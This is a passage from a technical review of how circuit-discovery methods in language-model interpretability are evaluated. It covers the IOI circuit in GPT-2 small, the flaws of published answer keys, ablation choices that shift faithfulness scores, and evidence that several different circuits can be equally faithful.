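The annotators also interpreted what the heads do, and some of their evidence doesn't depend on ablation. Wang and colleagues compared how much a Name Mover Head attended to a name with how strongly it wrote that name to the output, and found a correlation above 0.81. On random tokens, two of the three Duplicate Token Heads still attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token. To test what the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on, they patched in those heads' outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit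 difference almost as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did, while outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had little effect. These heads therefore mainly convey where the repeated name first appeared.

Researchers can also use an explanation of this kind to predict a model's behavior. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and GPT-2 small then gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, but a list of edges alone would not have suggested them.

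Other parts of the interpretation have much less support. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, and they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. They did not interpret the MLPs. The answer key therefore mixes components like the Name Movers, which several kinds of evidence support, with edges between heads and MLPs, which almost no evidence supports.

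### From a diagram to a list of edges

Wang and colleagues never examined most of the edges in the IOI answer key. Their diagram links classes of heads, which gives 88 pairs of heads if every head in one class connects to every head in the next. Each receiving head has three inputs, so these pairs can account for at most 264 edges. The answer key, compiled by Conmy and colleagues, has 1,041. Nearly all the rest are there because Conmy and colleagues added every connection between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output. A method therefore loses recall when it correctly leaves out an unimportant MLP edge.

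The lists also leave out token positions. Wang and colleagues defined a node as a head at a particular position, and their circuit contained 18% of the heads but only 1.1% of these nodes. An S-Inhibition Head, for example, belongs to the circuit only at the last token. In Conmy and colleagues' graph, a head is either in the circuit at every position or not in it at all. The Docstring circuit loses information in the same way, because one of its heads has different functions at two positions.

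Conmy and colleagues list 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit and Geng and colleagues list 963, probably because they count edges differently. The larger count probably includes the three links inside each head that join its query, key and value to its output. The gap of 78 is three times the circuit's 26 heads. Conmy and colleagues also count 32,923 edges in all of GPT-2 small, where Hanna and colleagues count 32,491, and the gap of 432 is three times the model's 144 heads. The Greater-Than lists differ by 27, also a multiple of three. The Docstring lists differ by 13, which fits only if that circuit uses some heads through just one or two of their inputs. If this explanation is right, the longer and shorter lists describe the same circuits.

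Choosing which connections to include matters more. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested their Docstring circuit only with all the connections between its eight heads, so Conmy and colleagues scored both that version and one with only the connections the pair had suggested were important. The logit difference here compares the right argument name with the highest-scoring wrong one, so a negative average means a wrong name usually scored higher.

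| Docstring circuit | Edges | Mean logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Manual, eight heads with all connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| Manual, suggested connections only | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC, small circuit | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC, pruned by logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, large circuit | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

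The 37-edge version became the answer key, although it reproduces the model's behaviour worse than the eight-head version does. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely matches the key and reproduces the behaviour about as badly. ACDC's 98-edge circuit comes much closer to the model's behaviour, but any edge outside the key counts as an error.

The other two edge lists come closer to the full model's performance. Conmy and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.24 for the IOI list, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. The Greater-Than list had a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for the full model.

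### Statistical tests of six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set out three properties of an ideal circuit, devised a statistical test for each, and applied the tests to the published circuits.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model on individual prompts. If the two are equally good at the task, each should score higher about half the time. The hypothesis under test is

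$$\left|\,P(\text{circuit scores higher than model}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1$$

and the circuit fails if the data reject it.

The independence test checks whether the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues corrupt the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact, and record the score on each prompt. If nothing relevant remains, these scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same prompts.

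The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure how much the score changes. They repeat this thousands of times to estimate how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. Removing any edge of the original circuit should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals did. If even one edge clearly falls short, the circuit fails.

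| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues list the Docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but this contradicts their appendix, where fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones. The Induction circuit did best among the trained models, but it has only six edges, and Conmy and colleagues had found it while working on automated discovery. The three circuits used as standard answer keys did worse.

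The equivalence test is very strict, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the Greater-Than circuit on 7%. Failing the independence test is more worrying for an answer key, since it suggests that relevant components lie outside the circuit. But this test can detect even a very weak dependence, so a failure doesn't show that much is missing.

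The minimality results matter most for overlap scores. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with those that mattered least, and found that they could remove about half of the Greater-Than edges and about 20% of the IOI edges with little effect on faithfulness. If half of the Greater-Than key is unnecessary, a method that found exactly the necessary half would have a recall of 50%. This may partly explain why ACDC's best-known run on this task had perfect precision but low recall.

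However, "unnecessary" has a narrow meaning here. Wang and colleagues counted a component as necessary if it mattered after they had knocked out others. Shi and colleagues instead remove a single edge while the rest of the circuit still works. Edges from the Backup Name Movers are therefore likely to look unnecessary, even though those heads take over when the Name Movers fail.

These failures don't mean the circuits are arbitrary. Shi and colleagues also compared them with random circuits built from paths between input and output. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits from trained models, corrupting the circuit did more damage than corrupting the same number of edges outside it.

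### Prompts on which the circuits fail

An average can hide prompts on which a circuit behaves quite differently from the model. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. For each of the three standard tasks, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, tried all million combinations, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's.

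| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst IOI case has an ordinary clean prompt, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction is "Tiffany", but the circuit's is "them". The replacement values outside the circuit came from a prompt in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. "Them" is a natural way to finish that prompt, so these values probably overrode the circuit's answer.

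uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the IOI circuit become active only when the gift is romantic. Of the ten worst cases, four involve a kiss and two a necklace. But the other four involve a basketball, and the data set has only eight objects, so this list alone is weak support for the idea. On Docstring, seven of the ten worst cases share one corrupted prompt, which has an argument called "file". In all seven the circuit predicts "file", a name that doesn't appear in the clean prompt at all.

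The Greater-Than circuit matched the model best, giving the same top prediction even in its ten worst cases. The two diverged most when a start year such as 1694, which leaves few correct endings, was paired with a corrupted year ending in 01, which leaves nearly all of them.

These figures exaggerate how badly the circuits do under the conditions used to find them. The original experiments paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one that had the same place and object, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired prompts regardless of place or object. With matched pairs, Conmy and colleagues measured a KL divergence of only 0.44 for the IOI circuit, though on just 50 prompts from a single template. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixing by arguing that no step in Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on the place or the object. That makes it a fair test of the explanation but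 a less fair test of the list of heads, because patching with matched prompts could never have found the components that process the object.

Some failures remained even with the annotators' original matched pairs. The averages fell, but the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the worst cases, the circuit confidently repeated the subject's name or produced a name from the corrupted prompt. If these failures occur because the annotation lacks a component, scoring against the annotation will penalize any method that finds that component.

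### Published circuits beside automated ones

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues scored the published circuits and those found by four automated methods in the same way. They ran each method 30 times per task and required every circuit to be the same size as the published one. On 100 new prompts, they replaced all signals from outside the circuit with values from other prompts, then checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, they instead checked how often the answer was a later year. Edge-SP is Subnetwork Probing applied to edges. Acronym is a task in which GPT-2 small completes an acronym.

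| Task | Published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-Than | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Docstring | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronym | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

On IOI and Acronym, the published circuit outperformed the average circuit from every method. On Greater-Than, two methods matched it. The IOI circuit's 99% doesn't contradict its failure on Shi and colleagues' tests, because a circuit can favour the right name much less strongly than the model does and still give the same answer.

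The Docstring circuit agreed with the model on only about a third of prompts, and the circuits found by three of the four automated methods did slightly better. With 100 prompts, the margins are too small to establish that the automated circuits are better, but they do undermine the idea that a circuit is worse the more it differs from the published one.

Two things likely explain the low score. Geng and colleagues used the edge-list version of the circuit, and Conmy and colleagues had already found that reducing the eight heads to a list of edges made the circuit worse. The model's margin in favor of the right name is also small on this task, averaging 0.48 in Conmy and colleagues' measurements, so a small disturbance can change its answer. The published edges still matter, since agreement fell from 34% to 13% when Geng and colleagues swapped half of the 24 edges for random ones.

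### When an imperfect key can still rank methods

An imperfect answer key can still show which discovery method is best, if its errors lower every method's score in the same way. Syed and colleagues had this in mind when they described the imperfections as noise.

The condition can be made exact for the area under the ROC curve. Let $a$ be the share of the key's edges that don't belong in the true circuit, and $b$ the share of edges outside the key that do. Suppose also that a method treats the mislabelled edges like any others: it ranks a true edge that the key omits as highly, on average, as the true edges that the key includes, and likewise for false edges. If $A$ is the area that the method would score against the true circuit, then its expected area against the flawed key is

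$$A' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $a + b$ is below 1, a method with a higher true area also has a higher expected area against the key. If half of the Greater-Than key is wrong and the key omits almost nothing, methods with true areas of 0.95 and 0.85 would score about 0.73 and 0.68. The order is still right, but the gap is half as large, so chance can more easily reverse the order when there are only three tasks.

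The argument fails when a method tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose the true circuit has 100 edges, and the key contains 80 of them plus 20 wrong ones. Two methods return 100 edges each:

| | True edges in the key | True edges missing from the key | Wrong edges in the key | Other wrong edges | Precision against the key | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 70% |
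| Method B | 75 | 18 | 0 | 7 | 75% | 93% |

Method A looks better because it repeats the annotators' errors, and the key penalizes method B for finding edges that the annotators missed.

Some evidence suggests that real answer keys have this problem. EAP resembles the annotators' procedure more than ACDC does. It beat ACDC when scored against the annotated circuits but came last on InterpBench's constructed models. We would expect this if the annotations favoured EAP, but the small gradients in the constructed models could also explain it.

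A key can also favour methods that use the same ablation as the annotators. When Conmy and colleagues compared three methods on IOI by replacing signals with corrupted values, as Wang and colleagues had done in their patching, ACDC had the largest ROC area. When they used zeros instead, HISP had the largest area at 0.792, followed by ACDC at 0.539 and Subnetwork Probing at 0.486. In the X-Proportion model, an edge that resampling can't detect made three sound methods look bad.

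A published circuit is most useful for detecting large failures. A method that misses all of the Name Mover heads in the IOI circuit has probably gone wrong, because several kinds of evidence support those heads' role. Small differences in overlap with the published circuit mean much less, especially between methods whose circuits already reproduce the model's behaviour as well as the published one does.

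## Is faithfulness one well-defined quantity?

Researchers can compare circuits by scoring how well each one reproduces the model's behaviour, but the scores depend a good deal on how they are measured. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit preserves 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with small, reasonable-looking changes to the procedure, and some versions gave a typical score well above 100%. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

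### Six choices

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into every faithfulness test.

| Choice | Common options | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers; heads and MLPs; separate query, key and value inputs; neurons; learned features | How small a part of the model the circuit can include or leave out |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Whether an ablation reaches everything downstream of a component or only chosen connections |
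| Ablation value | Zeros, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt | What information the replaced signal still carries |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the explanation names | Whether the test treats a head alike throughout the prompt |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run | Whether researchers look for the loss or the return of the behaviour |
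| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Which part of the model receives the replacement values |

Whether a circuit counts as minimal can depend on how finely the model is divided into nodes. In a blog post, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which one node does the whole task while two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Zeroing either constant node alone makes the answer wrong, so both seem necessary. But if a researcher treats the pair as a single node, zeroing it changes nothing, so the pair seems unnecessary.

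The combination of patching direction and the set of components patched matters more than it appears to. Researchers usually corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run. They can instead restore the clean values of the circuit's components in a corrupted run, but those values can then affect later components through connections that the circuit leaves out.

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two made all six methodological choices the same way. The studies also used different metrics, such as logit difference, KL divergence and the share of correct answers. Percentages from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

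### The IOI circuit under different tests

In the original test, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages. They did the same for the circuit's own heads at token positions where their explanation gives those heads no role.

However, their explanation also specifies how the heads connect. For example, the Previous Token Heads feed the Induction Heads but not the Name Movers. Ablating nodes can't test this, because it leaves intact every connection between two heads in the circuit, including those missing from the diagram. Miller and colleagues therefore repeated the test on edges and also varied other details.

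| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore the token positions in the explanation | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement values | Steadily higher |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher |

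The version that ablates edges and respects token positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. It is also the version with a median well above 100%, so the isolated circuit typically scores the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than GPT-2 small does. Miller and colleagues point out that a result like this would have lowered the original team's confidence and might have led them to include different edges.

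Rai and colleagues' results also show an effect of name order. They used EAP to find four IOI circuits, each from a different variant of the prompts. All four scored 0.32 to 0.45 higher in faithfulness on prompts like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave" than on prompts with "Mary and John", even the one found on the "Mary and John" order. Average faithfulness over both orders therefore depends on the proportion of each in the data set.

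O'Neill and Bui also measured a score above 100% for the published circuit. Its logit difference was 4.11, compared with 3.55 for the full model, which gives 116%. The score also depends on the choice of baseline. When O'Neill and Bui gave every attention head its corrupted value, the logit difference was −3.55. If we measure from that baseline instead of from zero, as Hanna and colleagues do, the same circuit scores (4.11 + 3.55)/(3.55 + 3.55), or 108%.

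No simple correction would convert one kind of score into another, because the same change can raise scores on one task and lower them on another. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the IOI score, presumably because some of the extra connections that node ablation keeps suppress the correct name. Makou and colleagues found the opposite on their text-copying task. When they kept all the outgoing edges of every component that contributed at least one edge to the circuit, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the edges ACDC had selected.

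The same is true of the ablation value. The IOI circuit does better with averages than with resampled values, but Makou and colleagues' circuits did worse with averages. With resampling, which ACDC had used to find them, the circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. With averages, accuracy was between 14% and 68%, and with zeros the larger models fell to near chance. A circuit may do best under the ablation that researchers used to find it.

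### Two ways to average

Even after settling all six choices, researchers have to combine the results from many prompts. Suppose a model and a circuit have these logit differences on two prompts:

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Circuit | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Circuit as a share of the model | 75% | 300% | 187.5% |

Wang and colleagues average the logit differences first and then divide, which here gives 2.25/2.25, or 100%. One could equally divide first and then average the percentages, which gives 187.5%. If $c$ and $m$ are the circuit's and the model's scores on a prompt, the two measures are

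$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[m]} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{c}{m}\right]$$

The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. The first measure doesn't show this because a shortfall of 1 on one prompt cancels an excess of 1 on the other. The second measure exaggerates the mismatch on the second prompt because the model's score there is small.

On the real IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score. The percentages also varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts, and that Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for this variation.

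Wu and colleagues think this variation is mostly harmless. They studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, on phrases like "The keys from the cabinets". A circuit built from averaged edge scores might fit some prompts better than others, so they found a separate circuit for every prompt, with a target of 826 edges each. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness (distance from a score of 1), but one reached about 20, so the circuit's effect was either about 21 times the model's or about 19 times as large in the wrong direction.

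The extreme scores came mainly from prompts on which the model barely responds to the difference between the clean and corrupted versions, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Wu and colleagues found that the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts. The same pattern mostly held for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. A second cause is that importance is spread over more edges when the response is weak, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of it.

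A small circuit can also match the model on a single prompt by coincidence, since two quite different functions can cross at a single point. This probably happened on the prompt with the extreme score, where a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 and adding edges raised this to around 80. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest recording the worst score at a given circuit size or any larger one.

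They recommend dividing one average by another, for two reasons. Discovery methods already add up edge scores over all prompts, so a measure built from sums tests what those methods are designed to find. Such a measure also gives little weight to prompts on which the model hardly responds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also divides averages, after subtracting the score of an empty circuit.

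Wu and colleagues' explanation deals well with the outliers, but it doesn't stop errors from cancelling. In the two-prompt example, the circuit is off by 1 on each prompt, yet dividing the averages still gives a perfect score. Averaging the absolute differences before dividing would avoid both problems, giving an error of 1/2.25, or 44%.

Small denominators can't explain all of the variation, because KL divergence has no denominator and also varies widely. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's test of the IOI circuit, the KL divergence was below about 4.0 for a quarter of the prompt pairings and above about 6.3 for another quarter. They recommend reporting high percentiles alongside the average, which takes more data than many studies use. Being 95% sure that a sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile requires 1,282 independent prompts.

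### Whether circuits repeat the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small gets IOI right more than 99% of the time, so a circuit that always chose the right name could score close to 100% on an average over IOI prompts, even though it would disagree with the model on every prompt the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. They ran the model on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. They then ran four circuits on these prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the model.

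| Circuit | Ablation value | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | Average | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Published, 26 heads | Resampled | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Average | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Resampled | 88.7% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Average | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
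| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Resampled | 90.5% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Average | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Resampled | 100.2% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a coin toss would match half of the model's errors. Nearly all the circuits did worse than that, so they usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one. The most striking case is the last row, where faithfulness is almost exactly 100% but the circuit matches fewer than one in five of the model's errors. The three automated methods all aimed to match the model's full output distribution, with no specific reward for right answers, but that didn't prevent these mismatches.

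Switching to resampled values lowered every circuit's faithfulness but raised its agreement with the model's errors. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because resampling also made the circuits disagree more often with the model's right answers, and a circuit that picks the wrong name more often will match more errors by chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the errors are just close calls, which any small disturbance could flip, by comparing each error with a right answer that the model had given by a similar margin. The published IOI circuit, tested with averages, still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched right answers and only 14.8% of the errors. Closeness mattered more for multiple-choice science questions in larger models. On one set of questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's edges agreed with 80.0% of the model's right answers overall, but with only 46.7%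 of the closely matched ones and 54.9% of the errors. On Docstring, EAP-IG's circuit reproduced errors slightly better than right answers when tested with averages. The IOI circuit therefore clearly fails to reproduce the model's errors, but this isn't true of circuits in general.

Zhang and colleagues partly repaired the IOI circuit by searching for attention heads to add at particular token positions. With the 63 additions they chose, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 new prompts, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reached at most 41.3% on errors. Shifting the published circuit's output towards the repeated name, with the same drop in agreement on right answers, raised agreement on errors to only 20.4%.

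With the additions, the circuit reproduced 137 more errors, many of which depended on the object in the sentence. When the team replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with the corresponding signal for "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137. Much of this influence passed through the S-Inhibition Heads, which were already in the published circuit but had been missing some of their input. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that components outside the published circuit respond to the object. These results are evidence that some of them do, and that they change the answer.

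### Does the ablation define the task?

One reply to Miller and colleagues' objection is that different ablations test different things, so there is no reason to expect a single score. They accept much of this. To complete an IOI sentence, GPT-2 small has to identify that a name comes next and then select the right one. Replacing activations with their averages over IOI prompts preserves the information that a name should follow, so a circuit can pass the test by selecting correctly between names. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that identify that a name is needed. The dispute over the edge in the X-Proportion model was similarly about what the task included.

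On this view, a researcher must also specify which prompts the averages come from. Averages over ordinary web text would remove much of the model's expectation of a name, so the term "mean ablation" alone doesn't specify which question is being tested. Mean ablation and patching between paired prompts can also test different parts of a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a Python task in which the two prompts in each pair share a variable name, but the name varies between pairs. Patching within a pair therefore doesn't test the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token, while mean ablation with averages over the whole data set does.

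*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this dependence on the protocol explicit in a statistical test of simplified models. The test has probability $p$ of replacing each internal variable. A pass at $p = 0.1$ certifies a different claim from a pass at $p = 0.5$, because the second typically involves replacing many more variables. On this reading, scores are comparable as long as researchers fix the whole protocol in advance, as the MIB benchmark does.

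Some of the six choices also follow from what the explanation claims. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should ablate edges, and that if they name token positions, their ablations should distinguish between those positions. By that rule, the measurement that gave a figure well above 100% is a fairer test of Wang and colleagues' diagram than the one that gave the original 87%.

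The reply works best for the comparison of zeros with averages, where the difference between the two questions is easy to state. It is less convincing for averages and resampled values. Both are meant to test whether the IOI circuit chooses the right name, yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the published circuit scored 95.6% with one and 64.4% with the other. Averaging mostly removes information, while resampling also adds information from another prompt, which may favour a different answer.

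Miller and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement values can matter, using a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When all the model's activations were replaced with averages, it answered correctly about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they were resampled, it was correct 0% of the time, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% when the rest of the model was resampled. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, and a circuit could include that location and still be overridden by activations elsewhere that favor a different sport. Few researchers say whether they expect their circuit to produce the right answer despite such interference.

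Other differences don't correspond to different questions. The IOI score rises with the number of prompts averaged, but a smaller sample only gives a noisier estimate of the same average. Wang and colleagues used roughly seven prompts per template and got 87% for the published circuit, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over 128 prompts and got 95.6%. The number of prompts may explain part of this gap, though Zhang and colleagues also measured from an empty-circuit baseline.

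Researchers can at least check whether a conclusion holds when the protocol changes, and several recent studies do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages instead of zeros. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a ranking of IOI heads that stays stable whether the replacement values are zeros, averages, resampled values or random noise.

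When a conclusion changes with the protocol, settling on one protocol makes the scores comparable but doesn't show that it was the right one. Geng and colleagues found that changing the ablation can change which of two circuits scores higher. If both ablations fit the researcher's question equally well, there is no agreed rule for choosing between them.

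## Can several different circuits be equally faithful?

Even after researchers fix the prompts, the ablation and the metric, more than one circuit may score well. A model can contain several routes to the same answer, and a circuit needs to include only one of them to be faithful.

### Two paths joined by OR

Chen and colleagues give a simple example in their work on logic gates. A model has two separate paths from input to output, joined by an OR gate, so it answers correctly if either path sends its signal. Suppose each path is a chain of three nodes that sends a 1 on clean prompts and a 0 on corrupted ones. To test path A, researchers run it on the clean prompt and corrupt path B. The gate receives a 1 and a 0, so the model still answers correctly. Path B passes the same test, so both circuits are fully faithful even though they share no internal nodes.

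Neither path is complete, because the model can still answer when researchers knock out either one. Only the two paths together behave like the model under every knockout.

Now suppose that an annotator found path A and published it as the circuit for the task.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Overlap with the annotation (IoU) | Can the model do the task without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1 | 1 | Yes |
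| Path B | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Both paths | 1 | 0.5 | No |

The example counts against both criteria. All three circuits are equally faithful, and choosing between them by size would discard half of the mechanism, because the smaller circuits each contain only one path. Overlap with the annotated circuit distinguishes them, but path B scores zero only because the annotator found A, and the one complete circuit scores 0.5.

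When either of two paths is enough to produce a behavior, the path a discovery method returns can be arbitrary. ACDC removes the first path it tests, because the other still works, and then keeps the second. With Edge Pruning, the result depends on the random starting values. EAP tends to miss both paths, because corrupting either one alone changes nothing.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

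In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then ran each possible subnetwork with everything else removed and found 85 that made no errors.

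They also tried to interpret each of the 85 circuits by assigning each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, so a researcher who settled on one circuit would still have hundreds of accounts of what it computes.

In the count of 85, two subnetworks are different circuits if they differ by even one connection, so the network doesn't necessarily contain 85 separate mechanisms. But choosing the sparsest circuit did not reliably narrow the set to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

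As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates. Language models perform many tasks with the same weights, so they may have less spare capacity per task than the logic-gate networks, and the counts can't simply be extrapolated to them.

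### How much repeated searches agree

Researchers can't list every subgraph of a language model, but they can repeat a search and see how much the result changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) began with the edge scores that most searches depend on. They patched every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates of the same effects often exceeded the mean.

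They then repeated circuit searches from the EAP family on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows averages over models and tasks. The last row leaves out subject–verb agreement because they did not paraphrase its prompts.

| What changed between searches | Mean edge overlap (IoU) | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
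|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn again, with replacement, from the same data set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New data set of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. The comparison on IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model covered seven configurations, which varied the gradient estimate, the way of combining scores and the ablation. Two returned the same six-edge circuit. The other five each returned between 3 and 12 edges, only one or two of which were in that circuit.

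However, all seven of these circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. They show that the search is unstable, but since none of them was faithful, they don't show that several circuits can be equally faithful.

### Different edges in pretrained models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched for a second one with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With everything else set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt. When the researchers removed either circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly below chance.

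Such different circuits can be found partly because the score measures only whether the right name ranks above the wrong one. Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning from different random starts. When the objective was only to get right answers, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 6%. The lowest overlap rose to 34% under the stricter objective of matching the model's whole output distribution.

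Some of these circuits may also do the task in a way that the intact model doesn't. By intersecting many circuits and pruning further, Chen, Jin and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the logits. Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers, which normally work against the right answer. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it probably attends about equally to every token. It would then lower the logit of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit succeeds by a kind of name counting that ablation makes possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues say their alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, but tests that run one circuit with the rest of the model turned off can't show this.

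Makou and colleagues kept their text-copying task fixed and varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC on four frequency bands and a mixed condition, three times each, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.79 on average in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 less, so most of the variation came from repeating the search.

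They then tested whether the differences between bands mattered. They started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges unique to one band. The added edges raised accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. Circuits from repeated searches were equally interchangeable. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit did about as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own.

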